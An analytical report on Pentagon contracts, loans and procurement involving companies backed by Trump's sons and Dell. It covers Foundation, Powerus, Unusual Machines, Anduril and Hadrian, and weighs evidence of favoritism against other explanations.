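Foundation said in February that it had sent two robots to Ukraine for testing, and Semafor reported in April that the tests had begun. Craig Smith, a journalist who traveled with the team, told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology organization, confirmed that no demonstration had taken place. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

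During a visit in July, the MK-1 had not managed to load mortar shells after 15 minutes of trying. Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry robotics company, watched a video of the demonstration and asked why anyone would want a humanoid for the job: "You just make an auto turret." Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, thinks the technology is at least a decade behind market expectations.

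The company is also short of money. It had told NewsNation (*AI-powered soldiers*) that it aimed to build 10,000 robots in the following year, but in August 2026 a South Korean supplier sued it for $1.25 million over parts for a planned 100. In early December LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). He alleges that the company missed payroll, owes vendors and creditors around $7 million, and fired him for raising concerns about Pathak's conduct. When it fired him, the company accused him of "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud." No court has yet tested either side's claims.

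Eric Trump is an investor in Foundation, so he gains if its value rises, and his shares could become worthless if it fails. The Next Web reported that the company was seeking $500 million at a valuation above $3 billion. A few research contracts cannot justify that valuation, but they can help persuade investors that the Pentagon will buy robots in bulk.

### Powerus and its interceptors

Powerus started in Florida around March 2025. According to AP's *New drone maker partly owned by Trump sons*, it mostly made drones for civilian jobs such as spreading fertilizer and fighting forest fires but was expanding quickly into weapons. By March 2026 it had raised $60 million and bought three rivals in six months.

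Powerus's Guardian interceptors are small drones that fly into enemy drones and blow them up. The military wants them because missiles cost far more than the Iranian attack drones they shoot down. The hardest part is the last few seconds, when both aircraft are moving fast and a human pilot is steering by slightly delayed video. AI can help by recognizing the target in the video and steering toward it. Bloomberg's *General Ousted by Trump Joins Firm Backed by President's Sons* (2026) describes Powerus as an AI-enabled drone company, but it is unclear how much of an interception the Guardian can do by itself.

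Massa reported for Bloomberg at the end of April, in *Trump family-backed drone firm signs weapons deal with US*, that the Air Force had agreed to buy some of these interceptors after a demonstration in Arizona. Powerus would not disclose the number or the price. Massa notes that the military often makes such purchases while deciding whether to adopt a weapon, so the first order may have been small.

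The next deal was potentially much larger. In July the Air Force awarded Powerus up to $90 million for what ABC News calls "aerial-denial unmanned aircraft systems", presumably more interceptors. A third deal, worth $22.3 million, is for equipment that detects and tracks drones. But according to Logos Press' *Trump sons-backed startup wins $22.3 million drone defense deal*, Powerus has not disclosed the customer, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon is the buyer.

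ABC News found that Powerus had no government contracts before March 2026, when the company announced the brothers as "notable investors". The first Air Force order followed within two months. The war with Iran had begun in late February and the military suddenly needed interceptors, so despite the suspicious timing, a company already building them would have done well that spring whoever its investors were.

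### The sons' stakes and the Gulf sales

Powerus told ABC News that neither brother advises it or is involved in its daily business, and that their interest is "indirect, held through American Ventures", the investment arm of Dominari. That account omits their stake in Aureus Greenway, reported by AP. Aureus is the golf-course company that Powerus is merging with to go public. The merger was still pending at the end of September, but once it closes, Aureus's shareholders will presumably own part of the combined company.

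According to Bloomberg's *Trump Sons Are Behind a $750 Million Push Into Drone Warfare* (2026), the brothers' fund invested in the golf company and a construction company that builds fitness studios in 2025, and both moved abruptly into drones a few months later. The builder's partner is the Israeli drone maker XTEND. AP asked Powerus co-founder Brett Velicovich why his company had picked a Trump-linked partner when hundreds of other listed companies have little or no business of their own. He replied that he was not a finance specialist and did not know.

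Velicovich is more convincing on the contracts. He told Massa that the Air Force would not choose a system "because of who's on an investor list". In March, Powerus also hired Charles Brown, a retired general who once led the Air Force, as an adviser. Trump had fired Brown as the country's top military officer a year earlier, so hiring him was unlikely to please the White House, but it could help Powerus sell to the Air Force.

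In March, Powerus also began pitching interceptors to Gulf states that Iran was attacking. AP's *Company backed by Trump sons looks to sell drone interceptors* pointed out that these countries were depending on the US military, which the brothers' father commands. A Gulf government might buy from Powerus hoping for better US military protection, even if nobody in Washington had suggested it. Pentagon procurement rules do not address this risk because the Pentagon is not the buyer.

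Bloomberg's *Drone Firm Backed by Trump Sons Is Pitching UAE on Weapons Deal* (2026) reports that Powerus was one of several drone firms that met officials in Abu Dhabi that month to pitch their products. It describes talks but no sale. Powerus later confirmed an initial order from the Pakistan Army in September, according to Mishra (2026) in *US Drone Firm Powerus Signs MoU With Pakistan Army*.

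### Unusual Machines and the Army's motors

Unusual Machines sells motors, cameras, video goggles and electronics for small drones, and runs an online shop for hobbyists. Its parts can be used in AI drones, but a motor works the same way whether software or a person flies the drone.

On 15 October 2025 the company announced that the Army's 101st Airborne Division had ordered 3,500 motors, along with cameras, video transmitters and flight controllers. The Army also indicated it might order another 20,000 components in 2026, according to Investing.com's *Unusual Machines stock jumps after securing U.S. Army drone components order* (2025). A small drone usually has four motors, so 3,500 would be enough for 875 drones.

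Newser's *Pentagon Taps Trump Jr.-Backed Firm for Big Drone Deal* (2025) reported that the chief executive, Allan Evans, declined to say what this order was worth. The $4 million in many headlines is the value of Trump Jr.'s stake in the company, not of the contract. The $800,000 figure also linked to this order comes from a different one, placed by the drone company Red Cat, which Unusual Machines (2025) announced twelve days earlier. Motors of this size typically sell for tens of dollars each, so the Army probably paid at most a few hundred thousand dollars for them, plus the cost of the other parts.

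Reports also differ on the size of Trump Jr.'s stake. The UnPopulist's *Crooked Trump Hands a Defense Contract to a Company* quotes the New York Times as reporting that the company gave him 200,000 shares for his help as an adviser, and that they were later worth about $2.6 million, or $13 each. DRONELIFE's *Donald Trump Jr. Joins Unusual Machines Advisory Board* (2024) says he held more than 330,000 shares, which made him the second-largest shareholder. At $13 each, 330,000 shares would be worth about $4.3 million. The two share counts are consistent if the 200,000 shares are part of the larger holding.

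The Financial Times found that the share price had almost tripled in the weeks before the company announced his appointment in November 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Some buyers may have known about the appointment in advance, but the price rise alone does not establish who was buying or why.

A spokesperson said that Trump Jr. had "never communicated with anyone in the administration" on the company's behalf or about the contract, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ethics questions loom over Trump Jr. benefiting financially from Pentagon drone deal*. Company and Pentagon officials also told the New York Times that he had not contacted the department. Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, called such contracts "very inappropriate" unless independent experts had checked that they served national security and were fairly priced. That standard is reasonable for a $620 million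 loan but probably excessive for a purchase of motors.

In October 2026, ABC News was still describing the 20,000 components as a potential order. Unusual Machines has invested in Powerus and also sells it parts, according to sUAS News' *Unusual Machines Makes $30 Million Strategic Equity Investment in Powerus* (2026). An Air Force order for Powerus drones can therefore bring Unusual Machines both sales and a gain on its Powerus shares. Reuters (2026) reported that Unusual Machines and an asset manager together invested $10 million in Draganfly, a Canadian drone firm, in September.

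### The import ban and the Pentagon's drone program

China makes most of the world's small drones, and American companies have struggled to match its prices. In a 2019 defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress began barring the military from buying Chinese drones and many of their components. Unusual Machines advertises its motors as "NDAA-compliant", meaning that they meet those restrictions.

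Civilian buyers could still choose new Chinese drone models until December 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their key components. Companies need FCC approval to sell almost any radio-transmitting device in the United States, so the decision effectively bans imports of new models. Models the FCC had already approved could stay on sale.

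The Pentagon is spending $1.1 billion on Drone Dominance, a program to build up American production of cheap armed drones and supply the military with hundreds of thousands of them. Buying 300,000 would limit the average price to about $3,700. Powerus wants a share of this money. Its sales of interceptors to the Air Force do not show that it has won any, because the program is for attack drones.

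An import ban can be worth more to a parts maker than any of these orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilian buyers in the United States use a million drone motors a year. A Chinese motor costs $15, and an American factory cannot make one for less than $25, so the factory sells none.

The government then bans the Chinese motors. The price rises to $35, and buyers cut back to 600,000 motors a year. A factory with a tenth of the market sells 60,000 at a profit of $10 each, and makes $600,000 a year. At the same profit per motor, an Army order for 3,500 would earn $35,000 once. The ban is worth about 17 such orders a year while it lasts. If investors value the company at ten times its annual profit, the ban adds $6 million to its value.

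Real companies would gain more slowly, because older Chinese models are still on sale and new American factories would push the price back down. The ban is also an expensive way to help one company. In the example, buyers pay an extra $12 million a year for motors, but the factory keeps only $600,000. Most of the rest covers the higher cost of making motors in America, and rival factories take the remainder.

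Unusual Machines' share price has also responded more to federal policy than to sales. It rose 8.4% on the day of the Army order. After the Wall Street Journal reported that the government hoped to make funding deals with drone companies, including Unusual Machines, the shares rose 27% by the next morning and later as much as 39%, according to The Daily Beast's *Don Jr. Makes Instant Millions From Pentagon Pete's Drone Revelation*. A $4 million stake would have made paper gains of about $340,000 after the Army order and at least $1 million after the Journal's report.

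Concern about Chinese drones is bipartisan and predates the sons' investments, so these facts don't show that the ban was a favor to the family. In December 2024 President Biden signed a law that would have stopped the FCC from approving new models from DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker, unless a security agency reviewed its products within a year and found them safe. The Trump administration went further by including every foreign maker. The president still had a conflict of interest, because his son was a large shareholder in a company that the wider ban would help.

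Foundation may get similar protection. The FCC has also banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, and 404 Media expects the ban to help American robot makers. Chinese companies sell humanoids for a small fraction of the $300,000 that Foundation wants to charge the military. The administration imposed strict rules on imported drones and robots while resisting binding rules on AI companies, and the sons' hardware companies have more to gain from the import rules than from the lack of AI rules.

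### Rivals without family ties

Some competitors have done well. The Army has sent 10,000 Merops interceptors, AI-enabled drones developed in Ukraine, to the Middle East, Massa reported. Unless each costs less than $9,000, that purchase exceeds the Air Force's spending limit under Powerus's July award. Merops has no reported connection to the Trump family. The import ban also helps every American drone maker, whoever owns it.

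Il Foglio reported that the brothers have invested in or advised at least four drone makers, all of which have won government contracts during this presidency. Dozens of companies are competing for this work, and presumably not all of them have won contracts. But the brothers' funds may have picked companies that were already likely to win, and their money may have helped. Powerus, for example, could afford to buy three of its rivals.

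Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette, an outside expert, told ABC News that the president was probably not choosing the contractors himself, but that everyone choosing them knew which companies his sons had backed. As with Vulcan, nobody would have to ask for a favor, and the brothers do not address this in their denials.

Their denials are also a little too broad. A Trump Organization spokesperson called them "passive, minority investors" with no part in these companies' strategic decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026). But Eric Trump's title at Foundation is chief strategy adviser, and he promoted its Pentagon work on television. The same article notes that no evidence has surfaced that either brother improperly used political connections to win business for their companies.

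The Air Force's test results from Arizona would be the best evidence of whether Powerus's investor list mattered. If the Guardian hit more targets than its competitors, or hit as many for less money, Velicovich is right that it did not. If the Air Force tested no competitors, it will find it harder to explain why it later offered up to $90 million to a company little more than a year old.

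## Michael Dell's Pentagon software contract

The largest of the four deals has raised suspicion about the president himself, who has owned shares in Dell Technologies since February 2026, and about his ally Michael Dell, the company's founder and chief executive. No one has reported that either of the president's sons is involved.

On 27 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that Dell Federal Systems, Dell's government sales arm, would supply Microsoft software to the military, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard for five years. The Department of War's *Contracts for May 27, 2026* (2026) gives an "overall estimated value" of $9.69 billion, which most outlets rounded to $9.7 billion. Some later reports say "nearly $9 billion", perhaps because of the headline of The Hill's *Pentagon's $9B Dell deal sparks Trump conflict of interest concerns* (2026), though the article itself gives $9.7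 billion. A rival's lawsuit puts the figure at $11.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026), and it is unclear why.

### What the Pentagon is buying

The military mostly wants ordinary office software: Windows, Office, and subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which combines office programs with email and online storage. The agreement also covers upgrades and a licence for computers that cannot connect to the cloud.

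The deal is legally a blanket purchase agreement. The Navy, acting for the whole Pentagon, settled the supplier and the terms in advance, and each service now places its own orders. Dell gets paid only when someone places an order, so The Next Web's *Pentagon gives Dell a $9.7bn contract to consolidate Microsoft licences* overstates the deal by calling it a guaranteed revenue stream.

The Air Force has placed an order worth $1.44 billion through April 2029 and committed $209 million at the start, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Contract to Dell Federal Systems*. The announcement describes the order as "sole-source", as any order under this agreement would be, because Dell is the agreement's only supplier.

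Little of this is new spending. The agreement combines money the services were already spending on Microsoft products, TechRadar reported, and continues an earlier agreement that Dell also held. The Coast Guard also gave Dell a $48 million order for Microsoft licences on 4 May, according to Govly's *Enterprise-Wide Microsoft Licensing Call Order to Dell Federal Systems* (2026).

### What a reseller earns

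When the Air Force orders a year of Microsoft 365, it pays Dell, which pays Microsoft for the subscriptions and keeps the difference. For that share, Dell will also handle support and track the licences, according to The Next Web.

Dell and Microsoft disclosed no terms beyond the headline figure, so Dell's profit margin is unknown. If the Pentagon ordered the full amount, each percentage point of margin would be worth $97 million over the five years, or about $19 million a year. Analysts expected Dell to report about $35 billion of revenue for a single quarter, so the full $1.94 billion a year would be only about 1.4% of its annual sales at that rate. The contract's share of Dell's reported revenue may be smaller still, because companies that resell other companies' software often have to record only their own cut.

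Dell's shares rose around 4% the day after the announcement, according to investingLive (2026). The company was worth about $200 billion at the time, so the rise added about $8 billion to its value. Dell could not make that much from a $9.7 billion agreement when most of the money goes to Microsoft, so investors were probably betting on the quarterly results due that evening. The shares then jumped another 30% or so in after-hours trading.

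### The nine-day competition

The Pentagon says Dell won a competition. According to Mealha's *Dell lands $9.7bn Pentagon contract*, Barry Tanner, the Navy's acting chief information officer, said officials had compared the bidders with one another and with prices on the General Services Administration's schedules. The agency is the government's central purchaser, and its schedules list products that companies may sell to federal agencies at pre-approved prices. Tanner said officials had also considered the "overall chain of value to the department", which is a vague criterion.

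According to a court opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Minburn Technology Group, LLC v. United States* (2026), the Navy issued its request for bids on 5 May and chose Dell on 14 May, "after a brief competition". At least three companies bid. The Next Web names CDW, Insight and Carahsoft as Dell's competitors, but it is unclear which of them bid.

Nine days is very quick for a purchase of this size, but there are innocent explanations. Every bidder would be selling the same standard products, so there is less to evaluate than with a new weapon. The agreement's five annual ordering periods end on 30 April 2031, which suggests the Navy had wanted to start around 1 May and was running late. The request's number also ends in "0002", so it may have been a revision of something bidders had already seen. Still, a short deadline favors the current supplier, which has most of its paperwork ready.

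Dell became the current supplier under President Biden, after a disputed contest. In May 2021 the Navy gave the previous agreement, worth $2.56 billion, to Insight Public Sector, whose price was slightly better, according to Washington Technology's *Insight scores early victory in $2.5B fight versus Dell* (2021). Dell complained that Insight had priced some items wrongly. The Navy agreed, took revised prices from both companies and gave the agreement to Dell, according to PubKGroup. Insight sued, arguing that one of Dell's emails to the Navy showed inside knowledge of Insight's bid. The Navy concluded that nobody at Dell had received Insight's detailed prices before Dell sent the email, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell’s $2.5 Billion Award Unaffected by Price Sharing, Navy Says* (2022).

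Dell could beat serious rivals for this work, and fight hard over it, well before the president owned its shares. This is the best evidence that the company did not need his help in 2026.

The Pentagon also defends the new agreement as a way to save money. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, expects savings of $422 million a year from ending duplicate spending on licences. If the Pentagon spends $1.94 billion a year under the agreement, that implies it would otherwise have spent $2.36 billion, a cut of about 18%. A similar deal for Oracle software, made in July and worth $7 billion over ten years, was expected to save $441 million over the decade, or about 6% (Collins, 2026, *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War*). The military may have had more duplicate Microsoft licences than Oracle ones, but the Pentagon's press release on the Dell award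 includes no calculation that could be used to check this.

Even if the estimate is right, it is a better argument for combining the contracts than for choosing Dell, because any winning bidder could have delivered most of the saving. The Pentagon also bought the Oracle software without a reseller, and it has not explained why it could not do the same with Microsoft.

### Minburn's lawsuit

Minburn Technology Group, a losing bidder, sued in the Court of Federal Claims in June to stop Dell from carrying out the agreement. The Navy had required every Microsoft product it wanted, several hundred in all, to be on the bidder's own GSA contract. Dell certified that they were, but Minburn alleges that the certification was false.

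Minburn's evidence is suggestive but thin. The official price list in Dell's bid did not itemize cloud products, though Dell offered to email those details on request. Dell attached separate spreadsheets of Microsoft products, but Judge Loren Smith could not tell whether those came from its GSA contract. A letter authorizing the resale of Microsoft products also named Dell Corp. instead of Dell Federal Systems. Dell replied that Minburn had not found any required product missing from the spreadsheets.

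On 17 August Smith refused to dismiss the claim and ordered the Navy to produce the relevant parts of Dell's GSA contract, which should settle the question. Minburn had found only 11 of the products in the GSA's online catalog, but Smith declined to rely on that search because the catalog changes constantly. The ruling means only that Minburn's allegation is plausible. Minburn separately claims that the Navy evaluated Dell's bid badly, and Zach Prince, in Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026), warned against confusing the two claims. It is unclear whether Smith has since ruled on either.

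These two claims are about paperwork rather than politics. Insight made much the same complaint about Dell's price list in a lawsuit years before the president bought any shares. Dell could lose the agreement if Minburn wins, even if no one has shown favoritism, and a loss for Minburn would also leave the question of favoritism open.

### The Dells' pledge and the president's shares

| Date | Event |
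|---|---|
| December 2025 | Michael and Susan Dell pledge $6.25 billion for "Trump accounts" |
| 10 February 2026 | The president's accounts buy $1 million to $5 million of Dell shares |
| 19 February | Trump tells a crowd in Georgia to buy a Dell computer |
| March | The president's accounts buy more Dell shares, in smaller amounts |
| 5 May | The Navy asks for bids |
| 8 May | Trump says at the White House, "go out and buy a Dell" |
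| 14 May | The Navy chooses Dell |
| 27 May | The Pentagon announces the award |

Trump accounts are tax-advantaged investment accounts for children, created by the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Dells' pledge would put $250 into each of the accounts of about 25 million children aged 10 and under. The money helps pay for a policy that carries the president's name, though none of it goes to him. Michael Dell also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, Mealha notes.

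Trump's May remark praising Dell came three days after the Navy asked for bids and six days before it chose a winner, according to dates in the court opinion. News reports had described the remark as coming less than three weeks before the award. The shorter interval means that officials could have heard the president recommend Dell while they were evaluating its bid.

The remark itself sounds less like an instruction. Trump was speaking at a Mother's Day event, and according to Common Dreams (2026) he had just talked about the Dells' $6.25 billion and how Michael Dell started making computers in college. The Daily Beast reported that he had told the Georgia crowd much the same thing in February. Nobody has reported that he knew the Navy was taking bids, or that anyone at the White House contacted the Navy about them, which is a big difference from the Vulcan loan.

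The White House said that Trump's praise reflected only the Dells' contribution to the children's accounts, according to The Standing. If so, he was not trying to raise the price of his own shares, but a very large gift to one of his policies earned a company free advertising from the president. That should worry people who care about federal contracting, even if Trump had never owned a share. He came close to acknowledging this link when he told supporters that the Dells weren't looking for publicity: "I give them publicity."

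Dell traded at $126 when the president's accounts made the February purchase, so $1 million to $5 million would have bought roughly 8,000 to 40,000 shares. Common Dreams estimated that by the morning after the Pentagon's announcement, Trump could have had a paper gain of $1.55 million to $7.74 million, assuming he had not sold. investingLive reported that his holdings were above $5 million, which is plausible given the March purchases and the rise in price.

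Only a small part of this gain came from the Pentagon award. The 4% rise after the announcement was worth about $12 a share, or $100,000 to $500,000 on the February purchase. The jump after the quarterly results was worth about $750,000 to $3.8 million. Most of the earlier gain came before the public knew about the award. The shares had also risen by as much as 14.6% after his remark on 8 May, though it is hard to know how much of that rise was due to the remark.

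The Trump Organization says outside managers make these trades, and the White House says the same about Trump's portfolio as a whole. Vice President JD Vance also said, "He's not making these stock trades himself." The number of trades supports this account. Dell was a small part of more than 3,600 in the first quarter, according to The Week's *Pentagon’s Dell deal boosts Trump investment*. But the February purchase of Dell was unusually large, at least $1 million. The Standing puts the quarter's trades at $220 million to $750 million in total, so the average was at most about $210,000. A manager could easily have made such a large purchase of a fast-growing company's stock without being told to, but someone did choose its size.

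Tommy Vietor, a podcast host who worked in the Obama White House, called the episode insider trading. Insider trading requires the use of confidential information, and there is no evidence that anyone used it here. The Navy had not asked for bids when the president's accounts bought the shares. Anyone who followed federal contracts could have guessed that a five-year agreement from 2021 would soon need replacing and that Dell would compete for it.

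### Whether the ties helped Dell

Ethics groups criticized the deal more carefully. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight said it "absolutely does ring alarm bells with regard to conflicts of interest". He and Margaret Dylus-Yukins of the Campaign Legal Center told reporters that it broke no current law, because presidents are exempt from the main conflict-of-interest statute. Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said in Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Awards Dell a Contract Worth Nearly $10 Billion* (2026) that nobody can tell where "personal profit making ends and policymaking starts" with this president.

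The president had a clear conflict of interest, because he owned shares in Dell while a department he runs was deciding whether to hire it. The sequence of dates is weaker evidence of favoritism than it looks. Dell already held the previous agreement, and the president praised the company so often that almost any award to it in 2026 would have followed a recent compliment.

Dell denies that its political position helped it win. Comparing the bids would be the best test of that, but the prices have not become public. All the bidders were offering Microsoft's products, so a lower price from Dell would make favoritism hard to believe, while a noticeably higher one would need explaining. Minburn's lawsuit has forced the Navy to give the court its records of the competition, which is more outside scrutiny than the Vulcan loan has had.

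If there was favoritism, it also cost taxpayers far less than $9.7 billion, because the Pentagon was going to buy Microsoft software from some company anyway. The loss would be the difference between Dell's price and the best rival offer, plus any harm to future competitions if companies conclude they need the president's friendship to win.

### How much the agreement has to do with AI

Hardly anything in the agreement concerns AI. The official notice does not mention it, and the Department of War's press release, *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom*, mentions it once, claiming that cloud subscriptions will speed up "combat-critical AI and data analytics". Microsoft sells an AI assistant for its office programs, and the military services might buy it through Dell, but neither announcement lists it.

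Large AI systems need rented computing power, which Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service. The notice includes only a "limited scope" for Azure, to help the military move some work to another contract. That contract, worth $9 billion, dates from 2022 and covers cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to MeriTalk.

Traders Union's *Dell Technologies gains Pentagon contract as Trump ties draw scrutiny*, relaying a CNBC report, says that Dell's sales of AI servers had grown 342% and its shares had tripled in a year. A binding rule that slowed data center construction would probably hurt those sales and the value of the president's Dell shares, but the military would still need to renew its Office licences.

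## How much federal money went to the sons' companies, and whether family ties explain it

The president's sons have no known stake in Dell, so the published totals for their companies exclude its $9.7 billion agreement. Those totals rose from $735 million in November 2025 to more than $6 billion in October 2026, partly because of new awards and partly because the later counts cover more companies and more kinds of award. Most of the money in the later totals went to SpaceX and Anduril, which already did a lot of business with the federal government when Trump Jr.'s firm, 1789 Capital, bought into them.

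### What each total counts

The Financial Times gave the smallest figure. Truthout quotes it as reporting that at least four of 1789 Capital's companies had won contracts "amounting to more than $735 million" from the administration in 2025. The total seems to cover the whole year, so it could include awards from before 1789 Capital invested. It may also include the Pentagon's loan to Vulcan, which is not a contract. If so, the loan makes up 84% of the total, and the other companies won about $115 million.

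The Washington Post published a more thorough count in July 2026, using federal contract databases, press releases and PitchBook, a database of private investments. According to Il Foglio, the Post found that 15 companies had won at least $3.2 billion in direct awards since the sons' funds invested in them. The companies also had $3.1 billion in options, which allow but do not require an agency to buy more later on agreed terms.

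Counting only from the date of each investment is an improvement because it leaves out money the companies won before the sons had any interest in them. But SpaceX and Anduril account for 97% of the $3.2 billion. The other 13 companies received $103 million in direct awards, or about $8 million each on average. Their long-term commitments were larger, totaling nearly $1.8 billion.

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the $3.2 billion as contracts, investments and loans. But that total cannot include Vulcan's $620 million loan, because Vulcan is one of the 13 companies that together received only $103 million. The Post probably counted the loan as a long-term commitment, along with $900 million that the Navy has promised to the manufacturer Hadrian. If so, those two companies account for about $1.5 billion of the $1.8 billion, and the other 11 share less than $300 million.

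Some of the 15 companies are also on lists of contractors approved to bid for future work worth up to nearly $200 billion. This figure is almost useless as a guide to their future earnings, because listed companies still have to compete for the work. For the planned Golden Dome missile shield, for example, the Pentagon has allocated as much as $151 billion and granted awards to more than 2,000 firms, according to ProPublica.

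ABC News counted more than $6 billion in "active or promised" contracts since the sons' investments. This total treats money promised for a factory that does not exist yet the same as money already received. The Post's direct awards and options add up to a similar amount, $6.3 billion, mostly by coincidence. ABC's total appears to include $2.9 billion that the Navy promised Anduril after the Post's article, and it may leave out SpaceX.

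| Count | Total | Largest part | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, November 2025 | Over $735 million | Vulcan's loan, $620 million (if included) | About $115 million |
| Washington Post, July 2026: direct awards | $3.2 billion | SpaceX and Anduril, $3.1 billion | $103 million |
| Washington Post, July 2026: options and commitments | $3.1 billion | SpaceX and Anduril, $1.3 billion | Nearly $1.8 billion |
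| ABC News, October 2026 | Over $6 billion | Anduril, $4.7 billion | Over $1.3 billion |

The political debate has mostly focused on the larger numbers. In August 2026, four Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the $3.2 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced the request in *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion* (2026), which mentions neither SpaceX nor Anduril, so a reader would probably assume that a dozen little-known startups had shared the money.

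### Anduril with and without the Maryland plant

Anduril makes drones, other weapons and the software that runs them. In June 2025, 1789 Capital took what ABC News calls a "major stake" in the company as part of a $2.5 billion funding round that valued Anduril at about $30.5 billion. The round's investors together bought about 8% of the company, so 1789 Capital's share must be smaller than that.

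Since then Anduril has won 135 federal contracts and received about $1.8 billion under them, according to the government's contracting database. On 6 October 2026, at Sparrows Point near Baltimore, Trump announced a much bigger award for a new Anduril plant. The plant will make parts for the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines, and Trump said it would also build autonomous submarines. The $6.6 billion reported in headlines is the cost of the whole project, of which the Navy is contributing $2.9 billion and Anduril $3.7 billion.

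Anduril's earlier contracts and the Navy's money add up to $4.7 billion. If ABC counted the Navy's full contribution, its total leaves a little over $1.3 billion for all the other companies. ABC probably did, since it attributes more than $1 billion to companies in mining, quantum computing and aerospace, and the drone and robot companies add roughly $100 million. With Anduril's $4.7 billion, these come to about $5.8 billion. Without the Navy's contribution, the sum would fall far short of $6 billion.

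Anduril's success is hard to credit to the sons. The company has had federal contracts since 2019, six years before 1789 Capital invested. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, was raising money for Trump years before the investment, so even if the administration favored Anduril, the sons may not be the reason. ABC's $1.8 billion figure covers only the 16 months after June 2025. Comparing it with Anduril's contracts in the previous 16 months would be more informative, but ABC doesn't give that earlier total.

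The totals are also a poor guide to how much money the family makes. Suppose 1789 Capital owns 1% of Anduril and the new plant raises the company's value by $1 billion (both numbers are invented). The fund's stake would gain $10 million, and the 20% of profit that fund managers usually take would be $2 million. ABC reports that the firm has six partners, including Trump Jr., and three founders. If all nine split that $2 million equally, he would get about $220,000 from a $2.9 billion award. A much smaller contract could be worth more to the brothers if it went to a company like Powerus, where their stakes may be much larger.

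### The proposed $15 billion loan to Hadrian

On 24 November 2026, Faturechi and Davis (2026) reported in *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr. Could Get a Historic $15 Billion Loan* that the Pentagon was considering lending $15 billion to Hadrian Automation. The loan would be two and a half times ABC's total for all the sons' companies combined, and ten times the largest loan commitment that OSC, the Pentagon's lending office, had announced.

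Hadrian uses AI and robots to make precision parts for weapons, ships and aircraft. The company argues that the Navy has to automate because it cannot hire skilled machinists fast enough, according to *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal reports that Hadrian has four manufacturing sites and that the federal government is effectively its only major customer.

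The loan would pay for a dozen automated factories, at an average of $1.25 billion each, to make munitions, drones, submarine parts and other equipment. Hadrian would build them with other defense companies and possibly some commercial ones. The talks are preliminary, so the parties presumably haven't agreed on an interest rate or repayment schedule. OSC's director would have to approve the loan, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026).

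Investors valued Hadrian at $7.87 billion in August, and the loan would be nearly twice that. Vulcan's loan was larger relative to the company, at about three times its value, but the government could lose far more money on Hadrian's. If the expected cost were 8% of the loan, as in the earlier example for Vulcan, Congress would have to provide $1.2 billion to cover it.

Some Pentagon staff doubted that Hadrian could expand and hire quickly enough, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon loan* (2026). The ban on OSC loans for purely military products could also be an obstacle, although one Pentagon document suggests that the factories could switch to commercial work. A former official familiar with the office complained that some senior leaders seemed to see it as "a pot of money" for deals outside its remit.

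The Pentagon would also become Hadrian's main lender and main customer. *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that former defense officials worry about how this would affect later contract competitions. If Hadrian bid for a Navy contract, the department choosing the winner would stand to lose up to $15 billion should Hadrian fail. This problem would exist even if no Trump had invested in the company.

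*Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon called the talks "early stages", disputed the $15 billion figure and repeated that political connections play no role in its funding decisions. The Pentagon also said the size under discussion was not extraordinary, because it had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals it had not yet announced. Once those deals are public, they will be a useful comparison. Hadrian said the report mischaracterized the talks, which it said involved a consortium of manufacturers rather than one company. If so, Hadrian's share could be well below $15 billion.

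1789 Capital said it holds a "minority stake" in Hadrian and is not involved in the government contracts of companies it invests in. It first invested in Hadrian in July 2025, and Hadrian described its participation in the August 2026 funding round as "major". Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, said his client had no role in Hadrian being considered for any contract.

So far there is much less evidence of favoritism toward Hadrian than there was for Vulcan. A White House official said that Hadrian had approached the Pentagon, which is the normal way to ask for a loan, and nobody has reported pressure from the White House. Hadrian's chief executive gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July, so the sons are not the company's only political connection. If OSC's leaders approve the loan without resolving their staff's doubts, they will need to explain why.

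### How to tell favoritism from good investing

One result in the Post's analysis looks bad for the family. The companies other than SpaceX and Anduril have gained more than three times as much government business as they had before Trump's second term. Five of the 15 won their first federal contracts after the sons' funds invested and while Trump was president.

Favoritism would produce this pattern, but so would a boom in military technology. The Pentagon began shifting money towards small, cheap weapons under Biden and has moved faster since. Young companies also tend to grow quickly, and a startup with one small contract can triple its business by winning two more. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare the sons' companies with similar ones that have no ties to the family.

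Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten drone startups backed by the sons won $30 million of contracts a year before the investment and $100 million a year after it. Ten similar startups without ties went from $30 million to $80 million over the same period. The standard calculation is:

effect of the ties = rise at connected companies − rise at similar companies = $70 million − $50 million = $20 million a year

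The connected companies more than tripled their business, but most of the increase would have happened anyway. This estimate comes from difference-in-differences, a method that here compares their growth with that of unconnected companies. The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the ties, and there is a good reason to doubt that.

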